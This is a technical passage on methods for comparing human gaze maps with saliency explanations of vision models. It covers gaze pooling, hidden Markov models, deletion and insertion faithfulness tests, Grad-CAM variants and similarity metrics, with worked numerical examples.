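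In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, each gaze map came from about 17 viewers. There were 68 participants in two training conditions, and half of them saw a given picture before training while the other half saw it afterwards. Seventeen is a respectable number for one map, but the "before" and "after" maps of the same picture came from different people, so some of any difference between the maps will come from differences between the groups of viewers.

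*BubbleView* (2017) describes a related check that pools the fixations of all viewers but one to predict where the remaining viewer looked. Researchers repeat this for each viewer and average the scores to estimate the human ceiling.

### What pooling hides

Split-half agreement can be high even when viewers look at different things. Suppose ten people predict whether a detector will find a van. Five of them put 80% of their fixations on the wheels and 20% on the windscreen, and the other five do the reverse. The pooled map gives the wheels and windscreen 50% each, which doesn't match any viewer's pattern. A random half of the ten will usually include people from both groups, so the two half-maps will tend to look alike.

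Now suppose all ten see examples of the detector's behaviour. Two of the windscreen group realise that wheels matter and start looking at them, while two of the wheel group switch to the windscreen. Four people have changed what they look at, but the pooled map is unchanged.

Such groups appeared in the explanation task, where some viewers were explorative and others focused. In *Eye movement analysis with hidden Markov models (EMHMM) with co-clustering*, Hsiao, Lan and colleagues (2021) divided 61 people viewing scenes into similar groups, 33 explorative and 28 focused. In a picture of a koala, the explorative group looked more at the centre of its face and the focused group more at its eyes. Qi and colleagues found a similar division when people searched driving scenes. One group scanned a broad area around the centre, and the other mainly followed the horizon.

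Pooling also prevents the researcher from testing whether the people whose gaze best matches the detector are the best at predicting it, because a pooled map yields one score per picture rather than one per person. Individual maps would allow this test, but they are noisy, so each person would need to see many pictures for their average score to be reliable.

### Hidden Markov models and entropy

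Gaze maps also discard the order of fixations, even when they come from one person. The hidden Markov models behind these groupings keep the order and individual differences. Each model represents one person's gaze on one picture as a small set of regions, with probabilities of starting in each region and of moving from each region to every other. The regions are "hidden" because the tracker records only positions, so the software must infer which region each fixation belongs to. It also chooses the number of regions, within limits the researcher sets. Qi and colleagues allowed between one and ten regions, fitted each model 200 times and kept the fit that made the recorded fixations most probable. A newer version, in *Consistent Eye Movement Patterns in Static and Dynamic Face Recognition*, includes fixation duration as well as position in each region.

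Co-clustering then groups people whose models are similar across all the pictures, and produces a typical model for each group on each picture. A person's score depends on how much better one group's models predict her fixations than the other's. Hsiao, Lan and colleagues found that viewers' scores on animal pictures agreed closely with their scores on vehicle pictures (a corrected correlation of 0.92), which suggests that the score captures a stable habit. They also found that people's fixations fitted their own group's models better than the other group's. This is weaker evidence of two distinct types of viewer, because the software had used the same fixations to form the groups.

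In that study, viewers made only about 13 fixations per picture, which isn't much data for estimating several regions and all the probabilities of moving between them. The models also don't rank the parts of an image, so a researcher still needs maps for a faithfulness score. She could use the models to find the groups and then build a map for each.

The models also provide entropy, which *Understanding the role of eye movement consistency in face recognition and autism* (Hsiao, An and colleagues, 2022) uses to measure how predictable a person's gaze is. Two viewers with identical gaze maps can differ in entropy. Suppose both look equally often at a van and a bus. One always alternates between them, so where she looks next is fully predictable from where she is looking now, and the entropy of her next move is zero. The other is equally likely to stay or switch, so the entropy of her next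 move is one bit, the uncertainty of a coin toss. The entropy of a full model also depends on how widely fixations scatter within each region.

Low entropy isn't necessarily a sign of skill. A viewer who stares at the sky in every street photograph has very low entropy. Hsiao, An and colleagues found that children with lower entropy recognised faces better (a correlation of −0.29 after allowing for age), but among adults entropy made no detectable difference, and where people looked predicted recognition better. In the vehicle-detector experiment, entropy rose after training, and that change needs to be interpreted separately from the faithfulness of the maps.

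### Doing without an eye tracker

Laboratory eye tracking is slow and expensive. One substitute is webcam software that estimates gaze from ordinary video of the viewer's face, so people can take part at home, as in *HumanVQA*. Its accuracy depends heavily on lighting and head movement. An error of 3° on the screen that Qi and colleagues used would be about 100 pixels, wider than many vehicles in a driving scene. A webcam study might therefore show which side of the street people looked at but not whether they looked at a van's wheels. Researchers should measure the error for each participant and choose the kernel and picture size accordingly.

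Finger tracking is an alternative to eye tracking. Lio and colleagues showed people blurred pictures on a touchscreen, and each picture became sharp just above the viewer's finger. Maps from 11 people using a finger correlated at about 0.72 with maps from 11 others using an eye tracker. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two eye-tracked groups of that size should correlate at roughly 0.90, so the finger maps are close to gaze maps but not interchangeable with them. Mouse tracking gave noisier results for individuals. *BubbleView* uses mouse clicks on a blurred image in a similar way. The blur is a problem for studies of detectors, because a viewer may never notice a small or half-hidden vehicle and so never uncover it.

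Manual selection, as in the drawing task of Müller and colleagues, leaves out places where people looked for an object that wasn't there, and it can include things they noticed without looking directly at them. A researcher could also ask viewers to mark the parts they think the detector needs, which would address their understanding more directly than recording their gaze. But manual selection interrupts the task and has the weaknesses of self-report.

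The last option is to predict gaze with a network. Yang and colleagues built the human saliency imitator, which takes a picture and a label and predicts where people would look while explaining the label. They first trained it on a large collection of free-viewing maps, then on the gaze of the 47 explorative viewers in their explanation task. On pictures not used in training, its maps correlated with the human ones at 0.88. Without the second stage of training, the correlation was 0.73, so free-viewing data alone were a poor substitute for gaze recorded during the explanation task. A simpler version given only the picture reached 0.875, so the label contributed very little. Most of the pictures had one obvious object, and a street with a dozen vehicles would be a harder test.

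A general-purpose model can roughly estimate a group gaze map without gaze data. Wang and Vallejo asked GPT-4o to list the points people would look at in 33 scenes, and the resulting maps had an average correlation of 0.52 with the maps from their ten viewers. Part of the match came from the prompt, in which they instructed the model to favour the centre slightly.

These predictors can't measure anyone's understanding. They were trained on the gaze of people who knew nothing about the model under study, and they will produce the same map for a picture whether or not a particular user has since learned how that model behaves. They could still be useful for quickly estimating where naive viewers look, provided their training task resembles the one in the study.

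## Scoring a gaze map by deleting and inserting parts of the image

A researcher can test whether the places people looked at matter to the model. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the two standard tests, which were designed to evaluate saliency maps without depending on human judgement. If a model recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, an accurate saliency map will highlight the road, but a comparison with human-drawn outlines of the car would count this as an error.

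### Deletion

Qi and colleagues scored their gaze maps by deletion alone. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Run the detector on the intact photograph and record its confidence.
2. Rank all the pixels from brightest to darkest on the gaze map.
3. Replace the highest-ranked 1% of the image with random noise.
4. Run the detector on the altered photograph and record its confidence again.
5. Repeat with the next 1%, for 100 steps.
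6. Plot the change in confidence against the share of the image removed, and measure the area under the curve.

In their photographs, 1% of the image is about 5,900 pixels. If the gaze map has a single bright peak, the first step removes a disc about 43 pixels in radius, which could cover a distant car completely.

Here is an invented example with much coarser steps. A close-up of a van splits into five regions of equal area. Viewers looked most at the windscreen, followed by the wheels, door, bumper and roof. A saliency map for the same detection ranks the wheels first, followed by the bumper, windscreen, roof and door. The researcher removes the regions in each order:

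| Regions removed | Confidence, gaze order | Drop, gaze order | Confidence, saliency order | Drop, saliency order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

If $d_k$ is the drop after $k$ of $n$ equal steps, the area under the drop curve is

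$$A=\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d_0+d_n}{2}+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} d_k\right)$$

This gives 0.2 × (0.30 + 0.55 + 0.70 + 0.75 + 0.40) = 0.54 for the gaze order and 0.616 for the saliency order. Both orders end with the same blank picture, so their scores differ only because confidence falls at different speeds. The saliency map scores better mainly because removing the wheels lowers the detector's confidence more than removing the windscreen does. A map whose first deletion step lowered confidence to 0.10 would score 0.72.

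Some papers plot the drop in confidence, as here, so that a larger area is better, while others plot the remaining confidence, so that a smaller area is better. In the example, plotting the remaining confidence gives areas of 0.36 for the gaze order and 0.284 for the saliency order. The two versions always agree on which map is better, because the two areas for any map add up to the starting confidence of 0.90. But a reader who mistakes one for the other will get the result backwards. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) attributes the "area over the perturbation curve" to Samek and colleagues and the "area under the curve" to Petsiuk, Das and Saenko.

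Similar labels can refer to opposite measures. Liu and colleagues report a "d-AUC" that measures the drop in confidence, and their best overall result on one set of everyday photographs is 0.756. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, report a "DAUC" that measures the remaining confidence, and their best result is 0.0155. Qi and colleagues write only "the area under the deletion curve", but they follow Liu and colleagues' procedure, so higher is presumably better.

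### Insertion

For the insertion test, the researcher starts with a blank or heavily blurred picture, restores the highest-ranked parts first, and records how quickly the model's confidence rises. A larger area under the confidence curve is better.

If both tests use the same fill, inserting parts from the top of the ranking produces the same pictures as deleting them from the bottom, in reverse order. Deleting from the top shows how much the detector loses without the top-ranked parts, while inserting from the top shows how well it does with those parts alone. These results can differ if either the wheels or the windscreen is enough for the detector to find the van. Deleting the wheels first then has little effect, so they look unimportant, even though restoring them first is enough for detection.

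### What to put in the gaps

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko filled deleted areas with a constant colour. Blurring small areas didn't work well, because a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings. For insertion they preferred to start from a blurred image, because pieces of an image on a plain background can create evidence that wasn't there before. For example, the classifier might label an oval piece a balloon.

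Liu and colleagues instead used random colours for deletion and a black canvas for insertion, where a model could mistake an inserted patch for a balloon. *POLY-CAM* (Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer, 2022) used a blurred picture for both tests, and *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) used the average colour.

One advantage of random noise in Qi and colleagues' experiment is that the deletion test altered the photographs in much the same way as their counterfactual questions, which also covered part of a vehicle with noise. However, each new sample of noise can produce a slightly different score, so it makes sense to average the score over several samples.

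### Which confidence to record

A classifier has one confidence value for each label, and the researcher should track the value for the label the model chose, even if it was wrong. A detector is harder to track because it produces many candidate boxes, which move as the picture changes. If the researcher records only the highest vehicle confidence anywhere in a street photograph, deleting a van may not change that value, because the detector still finds a bus.

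Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) addressed this in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*. After each alteration, they compared the original detection with every new candidate box and kept the highest match score. The score is the product of three numbers: how much the boxes overlap, how similar their class probabilities are, and the detector's confidence that the new box contains any object. If the overlap is 0.8, the class similarity 0.95 and the object confidence 0.7, the score is about 0.53. A low value for any of the three makes the score low, so a box around the neighbouring bus won't count as the van.

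The same method can score a box that the detector never reported, such as one around a van it missed. This matters for gaze recorded during forward simulation, because a viewer may look at a half-hidden van for a long time and correctly predict that the detector will miss it. If the researcher tracks only the scores of detected vehicles, deleting the van will probably change nothing, and the viewer's gaze map will score lower for the time she spent looking at it, even though her prediction was right. Tracking the missed van's score as well would show which parts of the van the detector responded to weakly, but not whether the viewer expected a miss.

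### How far to go

Vehicles often take up a small part of a driving scene. Once they are deleted, the detector's confidence can fall little further, so the rest of the curve is nearly flat for any map. Liu and colleagues therefore stopped when the area they had altered equalled the total area of the detected boxes. Stopping early makes the difference between the maps easier to see. In the van example, the gaze order's score is 88% of the saliency order's over the full curve, but only 70% over the first two steps (0.115 against 0.165).

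This limit applies only to the amount removed, so a map can still get credit for marking something outside the boxes. That is useful because detectors use an object's surroundings. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues found that a tap outside the box helped a detector find a sink.

Another reason to stop early with gaze maps is that people look at only a small part of most pictures. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues reused the deliberate gaze from the scene-recognition study of lighthouses, offices and deserts. The pooled gaze covered at least 10% of the image in only 5 of the 20 pictures of single objects, even after they had widened each fixation into a spot. Outside the area the gaze covers, a gaze map provides no meaningful ranking. If the spots fade out gradually without reaching zero, the software will still produce an order, but it will mostly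 reflect distance from the nearest fixations. Qi and colleagues don't mention a limit on the area they deleted.

The number of steps probably matters less. Liu and colleagues used 100, Englebert and colleagues used 224, and Nielsen and colleagues removed 5% at a time up to 45%. More steps give a smoother curve, but each one requires another run of the model.

### Only the ranking counts

Gomez and colleagues point out that both tests use only the order of the values in a map and ignore the values themselves. In the van example, suppose one group of viewers divided their gaze among the five regions as 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%, and another group as 90%, 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Both groups get the same score of 0.54, although the second looked almost only at the windscreen.

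They suggest two extra measures, sparsity and deletion correlation. Sparsity is the map's highest value divided by its average, after rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1. It is 2.7 for the first group and 4.7 for the second, so it distinguishes the groups but doesn't measure anything about the model. Deletion correlation compares each region's brightness in the gaze map with the drop in confidence when the researcher removes that region. Removing the regions in gaze order lowers confidence by 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.05 in turn, which gives a correlation of 0.94 for the first group and 0.71 for the second. The first group's gaze was more nearly proportional to each region's effect on the detector's confidence.

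The insertion version of this correlation has been less useful so far. When Gomez and colleagues tried it on 11 saliency methods and attention-based models, nearly all the values were close to zero. They note that nobody designed these methods to make brightness match importance. Brightness in a human gaze map may not match importance either, since a person may look at a windscreen for longer simply because it is harder to make out.

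### Altered images are unlike anything the model has seen

A photograph with a third replaced by noise looks very different from the photographs in a detector's training data. The detector's confidence may fall because the picture is unfamiliar, even if the missing parts were unimportant. Gomez and colleagues gradually covered 100 bird photographs and examined how a classifier represented them internally. Once 40% of each photograph was covered, the representations were far from those of ordinary photographs. The representations of blurred pictures also moved away, but less far. This evidence comes from a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances, so it supports the concern but doesn't show how much the scores are affected.

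Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured the effect on scores. They trained a transformer, a network that divides its input into patches and exchanges information between them, to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They then made saliency maps for 116 test scans with seven methods and deleted patches in steps of 5%. They tried three fills: an extreme black, an extreme white, and the lowest brightness in each scan. They also tried attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the transformer's calculations so that there is no gap to fill. The table shows the remaining confidence (lower is better) for deletion in random order and for the two best methods:

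| How they removed patches | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White fill | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Lowest brightness in the scan | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The best map beat random order by only 0.009 with the black fill, compared with 0.176 with attention masking. With the black fill, random order scored close to one third, the score expected from guessing among three options, so the first few black patches probably disrupted the model's predictions wherever they were.

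Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods depends on the fill. The top two methods do change places, but their confidence intervals overlap heavily with every fill. The study gives stronger evidence that a bad fill can nearly erase the difference between a good map and a random one. Among the fixed fills, black did this much more than white or the lowest brightness. The study covers one task and one model, which classified only 57% of the scans correctly. The low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, since a map can be faithful to a poor model, but the effects may differ in size for a detector in street scenes.

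The finding matters for comparing gaze maps from before and after training. If random noise disrupts the detector the way black disrupted the MRI model, better and worse gaze maps will get almost the same score. The researcher can check for this by also deleting parts in random order. If even a good saliency map scores barely better than the random order, the test is too insensitive to show a change in gaze.

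There are several possible remedies, but none is ideal for gaze maps:

- **Attention masking** needs a transformer, and the detector in Qi and colleagues' experiment, YOLOv5s, is a convolutional network.
- **Retraining** the model on altered images would make such images familiar. But Nielsen and colleagues object that the researcher would then be testing a different model. This is a serious problem if the aim is to find out what users understand about the original one.
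- **More natural fills** try to keep the altered picture close to what the model has seen. Poolpol and colleagues cite a method called ROAD as an example. This seems the most practical option for a detector.
- **Tiny changes** avoid gaps altogether. Nielsen and colleagues add a faint copy of the map to the image and measure how much the model's accuracy falls. Their test favoured maps made from plain gradients. This isn't surprising, because a gradient shows how to change each pixel to affect the output most. A gaze map contains no such directions, so adding it would just brighten the places people looked at.

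### When deletion and insertion disagree

Nielsen and colleagues found that some maps did well on one of the two tests and badly on the other. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) offers an explanation. Deletion starts from the real image, so its early steps test the model on pictures close to the original. Insertion starts from an artificial picture, and a map that spreads widely does well because it also restores useful secondary information. The paper therefore prefers deletion. This argument applies mainly to the early steps, since a deletion test that runs to the end also finishes with an artificial picture.

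Liu and colleagues tested whether saliency maps that looked more like human gaze were also more faithful to two detectors. They found weak positive correlations on insertion (0.18 and 0.09) and no detectable relation on deletion. A researcher who ran only one test could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on which one they chose.

Englebert and colleagues combine the tests by subtracting the deletion score (remaining confidence) from the insertion score. This rewards maps that do well on both, but it can hide a disagreement between the tests. A map scoring 0.6 on insertion and 0.2 on deletion gets the same result as one scoring 0.8 and 0.4, although the first does better on deletion and the second on insertion. Reporting both scores is better. Englebert and colleagues also call visual inspection the "golden standard" for comparing saliency maps, which seems wrong if the aim is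 faithfulness rather than plausibility.

### Scattered maps and smooth maps

Some saliency methods mark thousands of separate pixels. Deleting them leaves small holes all over the object, which break up its edges and textures. This may hurt the detector's performance more than one solid hole of the same total area, even if none of the pixels was especially important. Liu and colleagues suspected that this affected their results for Faster R-CNN, a detector with fragmented saliency maps. Those maps seemed to do better than human gaze maps on deletion, but gaze maps did better on insertion in most cases.

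Results from Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues fit the same explanation. They compared their smooth maps with maps made from plain gradients, which are usually speckled. The two were almost equal on deletion, with remaining confidence of 0.044 and 0.046, but the smooth maps scored higher on insertion, at 0.56 against 0.46. A smooth map restores a whole wheel or door, while a few thousand scattered pixels on an empty canvas don't form a recognizable object.

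Gaze maps are always smooth because the researcher blurs every fixation. This probably puts them at a disadvantage against scattered saliency maps on deletion and at an advantage on insertion, regardless of where people looked. But fine detail doesn't guarantee a good deletion score. On 5,000 everyday photographs, Liu and colleagues found that the detailed maps from FullGrad-CAM, a version of Grad-CAM they had adapted for detectors, did worse than ordinary Grad-CAM on both deletion (a drop of 0.521 against 0.741) and insertion (0.004 against 0.109).

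A simple precaution is to blur the saliency map with the same kernel as the gaze map and score it again. If the gap between the two maps' scores closes, the blurring caused it. This check would be useful for the comparison by Qi and colleagues, which used gaze maps blurred at 30 pixels and saliency maps from a method closely related to FullGrad-CAM.

Saliency maps may also have an advantage because the researcher can compute them for a single output. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged their Grad-CAM maps over the three possible diagnoses, the remaining confidence rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for random order. A gaze map of a street photograph similarly combines everything the viewers considered, so it is fairer to compare it with a saliency map for all the detected vehicles than with one for a single van.

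### Asking people to classify the parts

Deletion and insertion can show whether the places people look at matter to a model. Müller and colleagues also tested whether the places a model relies on are useful to people. In each of the 60 pictures from the scene-recognition study, they covered everything except the most important 5%. They chose that 5% in four ways: from people's gaze, from the areas people had drawn around, from Grad-CAM, and from XRAI, a saliency method that divides the image into regions and ranks them. The last two explained the decisions of the same network, ResNet-152.

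Participants saw a label such as "desert", then one of these segments, and pressed a key to say whether they matched. In the first experiment, 24 people made errors on 6.0% of the gaze segments, 7.1% of the drawn ones, 9.5% of the Grad-CAM ones and 13.2% of the XRAI ones. But wrong labels were often easy to reject, since a dark rectangle is obviously not part of a desert. In the second experiment, another 24 people had to distinguish similar scenes, such as lighthouses and windmills. Müller and colleagues also gave the segments to the network and counted how often the correct label was among its top five guesses out of 365:

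| Source of the segment | People's errors, all pictures | People's errors, single objects | People's errors, indoor scenes | Network correct, single objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 7.7% | 4.0% | 6.2% | 35% |
| Drawing | 7.8% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 80% |
| Grad-CAM | 12.0% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 14.4% | 7.5% | 16.2% | 50% |

People did better overall with segments that other people had chosen, but Grad-CAM was just as good as gaze for indoor scenes. It did badly on lighthouses and windmills because it tended to mark the lower part of the building. Ratings from 32 participants, who judged how well each segment represented its label, showed much the same pattern.

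More surprisingly, the network did far better with the drawn segments than with the gaze segments, although people found the two about equally easy and both covered similar parts of the pictures. It even did better with the drawn segments than with those from the saliency methods meant to explain it. Müller and colleagues suspect the cause was the shape of the gaze segments, which were often separate blobs with sharp edges. People could ignore this shape, but perhaps the network couldn't. The researchers propose testing this by gradually fading the picture around the places people looked at, or by giving saliency segments the same blobby shape.

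Segment size also affected the results. At 5%, the network recognised none of the indoor scenes from any kind of segment. With XRAI segments larger than 30%, the correct label was among its top five predictions about 90% of the time, although people had done worst with XRAI segments at 5%.

Giving the network a segment on a black background amounts to a single step of the insertion test. If Müller and colleagues are right about the blobs, a gaze map can get a poor insertion score even if it marks the right places. The participants' low error rates show that gaze picks out parts of the image that are informative to people. They don't measure whether anyone understood the network, because the participants were recognising the scenes themselves and never had to predict what the network would do.

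## Comparing a gaze map directly with a saliency map

Researchers can also score a gaze map by its similarity to a saliency map. This is usually quicker than deletion and insertion, but it adds another source of error. If the maps differ, the viewers may have looked in the wrong places, or the saliency map may not accurately show the features the model uses.

### Choosing the model's map

Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if a value in the picture or inside the network changed slightly. Grad-CAM is a popular example. The last convolutional layer of a classifier produces a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each one responds to some pattern, such as a round edge, and records how strongly the pattern appears at each place. Grad-CAM gives every feature map a weight, which is the average effect that a small increase in its values would have on the score of the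 chosen label. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, write this as

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p,q}\frac{\partial y}{\partial F^k_{p,q}},\qquad S=\max\!\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k F^k\right)$$

Here $y$ is the label's score before the network converts it to a probability, $F^k_{p,q}$ is the value of feature map $k$ at row $p$ and column $q$, $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, and $S$ is the saliency map. The saliency map is coarse. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, the grid for a 448-pixel-wide picture had 14 cells on each side, so each cell covered 32 by 32 pixels. Enlarging such a grid produces smooth blobs that look rather like a gaze map, whether or not they are accurate.

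Grad-CAM's averaging step can highlight the wrong objects when the model is a detector. If a feature map responds to wheels and a researcher wants to explain the detection of one van, the averaged weight applies to the whole picture, so the saliency map also highlights the wheels of every other vehicle. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the averaging. Their FullGrad-CAM multiplies each value in a feature map by the gradient at the same place, and adds up the maps for all the detected objects. They tested two detectors on driving scenes, and for both, FullGrad-CAM's maps matched the gaze of people searching for vehicles better than Grad-CAM's did.

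Perturbation methods don't need access to the model's internals. The researcher covers a region $U$ of picture $x$ and runs the model again. The region's importance is the fall in the score, $y(x)-y(x_{-U})$, where $x_{-U}$ is the picture with that region filled in. Covering one pixel at a time can take hours per picture, so researchers cover patches, or many random areas at once as in RISE. Even within one method, the result depends on patch size and fill, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) explains.

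Only some networks compute attention weights. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each with its own weights over the image patches. Researchers may use one head's weights or combine those of many layers, as in the "rollout" maps that *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) compares with human fixations. A weight shows how much a head draws on a patch, but later layers may make little use of that information. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites work by Michel and others, who found that the heads with the highest average weights weren't necessarily the most important for the task.

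### How much saliency methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind makes assumptions, for example about what it means for part of a picture to be absent. They cite a study by Krishna and others that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. A gaze map that agreed perfectly with one method's explanation would often agree only moderately with another's.

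Some saliency maps may have little to do with what the model learned. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a test by Adebayo and others, who replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and found that some saliency methods still gave similar maps. If a viewer's gaze matches such a map, the match is probably due to the picture, for example because both follow the outlines of objects.

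The choice of method can also change which model looks most human. Morrison, Mehra and Perer, in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, compared four classifiers with human attention masks, which mark the areas people considered important, for 100 photographs. Their score was intersection over union, the area that two maps share divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

| Classifier | Type | XRAI | Grad-CAM |
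|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Attention-based | 0.079 | 0.264 |
| CaiT | Attention-based | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.221 | 0.189 |

Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks agree more with people under XRAI, and attention-based networks under Grad-CAM. Their results only partly support this. Swin moved from last place under XRAI to first under Grad-CAM, but CaiT scored below both convolutional networks with either method. Even so, switching the saliency method more than tripled Swin's score for the same photographs and people.

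A low similarity score is weak evidence that viewers misunderstand the model until the researcher has checked the saliency map. She can run deletion and insertion tests on the map and repeat the comparison with a saliency method from another family. If the viewers' gaze matches a Grad-CAM map but not a perturbation map, she should report both results.

### Maps selected or written to match people

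For each of their transformer-based captioning models, which had 32 attention heads, Christian and colleagues reported the head that best matched human gaze. They did the same for two large ready-made models, one of which, Molmo, had 784 heads. To avoid a lucky fit, they chose the head using 160 images and scored it on the other 40, rotating the images so that each was used for scoring once. They estimated that choosing the head using all the images would have inflated the correlation by at most 0.003.

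This precaution guards against a lucky match, but the most human-looking of the 784 maps may still come from a head that has little effect on the caption. That was acceptable for comparing how human-like the attention in different designs could be. In a study of users, choosing a map this way would be circular, because the researcher would use human gaze to choose the standard and then judge human gaze by it. She could instead switch off each head in turn and keep those whose removal changes the output most.

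Asking a model where to look can also mislead. Wang and Vallejo, in their June 2026 study of GPT-4o, describe its maps as "risk heatmaps" and say they prompted it to identify potential risks. But the prompt in their appendix instructs GPT-4o to act as an expert on visual saliency, predict where many people would look during ten seconds of free viewing, and give 20 to 25 points. The recommended weights are high for faces, people, vehicles, hazards, animals and readable text. The prompt therefore already contained much of what psychologists know about free viewing.

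The maps' correlation with people's gaze averaged 0.52 and ranged from 0.19 to 0.78 across the pictures. Given the same prompt, Gemini Pro reached 0.57, Gemini Flash 0.51 and Claude 0.43. These figures measure how well a model can predict where people look. They don't show which features the model uses, and neither do Zhang's maps from Qwen3-VL. A model could predict perfectly that people look at faces and still ignore faces when it judges whether a street is dangerous. If users' gaze matched such a map, it would show that they looked where people usually look.

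Researchers can test such models by perturbation instead. *HumanVQA* did this with D-RISE, the version of RISE for detectors. It compared only how widely the D-RISE maps and gaze maps spread, not whether they marked the same places.

### Five similarity scores

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) found in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* that the common scores can rank the same maps differently. In the formulas below, $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the values of the saliency map and the gaze map at pixel $i$.

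**Pearson correlation** measures whether the two maps are high and low in the same places:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)(Q_i-\bar Q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (P_i-\bar P)^2\,\sum_i (Q_i-\bar Q)^2}}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and making a whole map brighter or raising its contrast evenly doesn't change it. It penalises a map equally for marking places nobody looked at and for missing places people looked at.

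**Histogram intersection** is the amount of overlap after the researcher has scaled each map to add up to 1:

$$\text{SIM}=\sum_i \min(P_i,Q_i)$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when a saliency map covers everything people looked at, and it drops less for extra areas than for missing ones. It is also very sensitive to blur, so two maps centred on the same spot score 1 only if their blurs are equally wide.

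**Normalised scanpath saliency** uses the fixations themselves instead of a smoothed gaze map. The researcher rescales the saliency map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the $N$ fixated points $x_n$:

$$\text{NSS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_n)-\mu_P}{\sigma_P}$$

A score of 1 means that people looked at places one standard deviation brighter than average. The score is higher for maps that are bright at the fixations and dark elsewhere.

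**AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the saliency map is brighter at a randomly chosen fixation than at a randomly chosen point in the picture, with ties counting as half. A map that does no better than chance scores 0.5. Like deletion, AUC uses only the ranking of the values. A map scores well if its brightest areas are where people looked, and faint marks elsewhere have little effect on the score.

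**Shuffled AUC** takes the comparison points from people's fixations on other pictures. These cluster near the middle, so a map doesn't score higher for predicting centre bias, the general tendency to look there. It scores higher for marking what people looked at in this particular picture.

Suppose a close-up of a van has four regions of equal size: wheels, windscreen, bumper and roof. Viewers divided their fixations among them as (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), and the detector's saliency map gives them (0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1). Both maps have a mean of 0.25. The differences from the mean are (0.25, 0.05, −0.15, −0.15) for gaze and (0.15, −0.15, 0.15, −0.15) for the model, so

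$$r=\frac{0.0375-0.0075-0.0225+0.0225}{\sqrt{0.11\times 0.09}}=\frac{0.03}{0.0995}\approx 0.30$$

The intersection is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.70, so the same pair of maps looks like a poor match on one score and a fairly good match on the other.

The other three scores can be calculated from the same numbers. The saliency map is one standard deviation above its mean at the wheels and bumper and one below it elsewhere. These two regions received 60% of the fixations, so the normalised scanpath saliency is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. Because they cover half the picture, the AUC is 0.55. If the wheels are near the middle of the frame, so that 70% of fixations on other pictures would land in the two regions, the shuffled AUC is 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

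It helps to put a blank saliency map, with 0.25 everywhere, through the same calculations:

| Score | Detector's map | Blank map |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.30 | Undefined (no variation) |
| Histogram intersection | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Normalised scanpath saliency | 0.20 | Undefined (no variation) |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Shuffled AUC | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The blank map also gets an intersection of 0.70, so marking the wheels did not raise the detector's map above a blank one on that measure. The problem is less extreme with real pictures, but it remains. On a benchmark of 300 photographs, Bylinskii and colleagues found that a blank map had an average intersection of 0.33 with human gaze. One viewer's map scored only 0.38, because it left out many places that other people looked at. They scored the blank map's correlation as zero, while the single viewer's map had a correlation of 0.53.

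Two nearly flat maps can even score close to 1 on overlap with no correlation. If the gaze map is (0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24) and the model's map is (0.26, 0.24, 0.26, 0.24), the intersection is 0.98 and the correlation is zero. In *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, one model had nearly perfect scores on two overlap measures for chest X-rays but a correlation near zero. The paper counts this as strong explainability in medical tasks, which seems far too generous.

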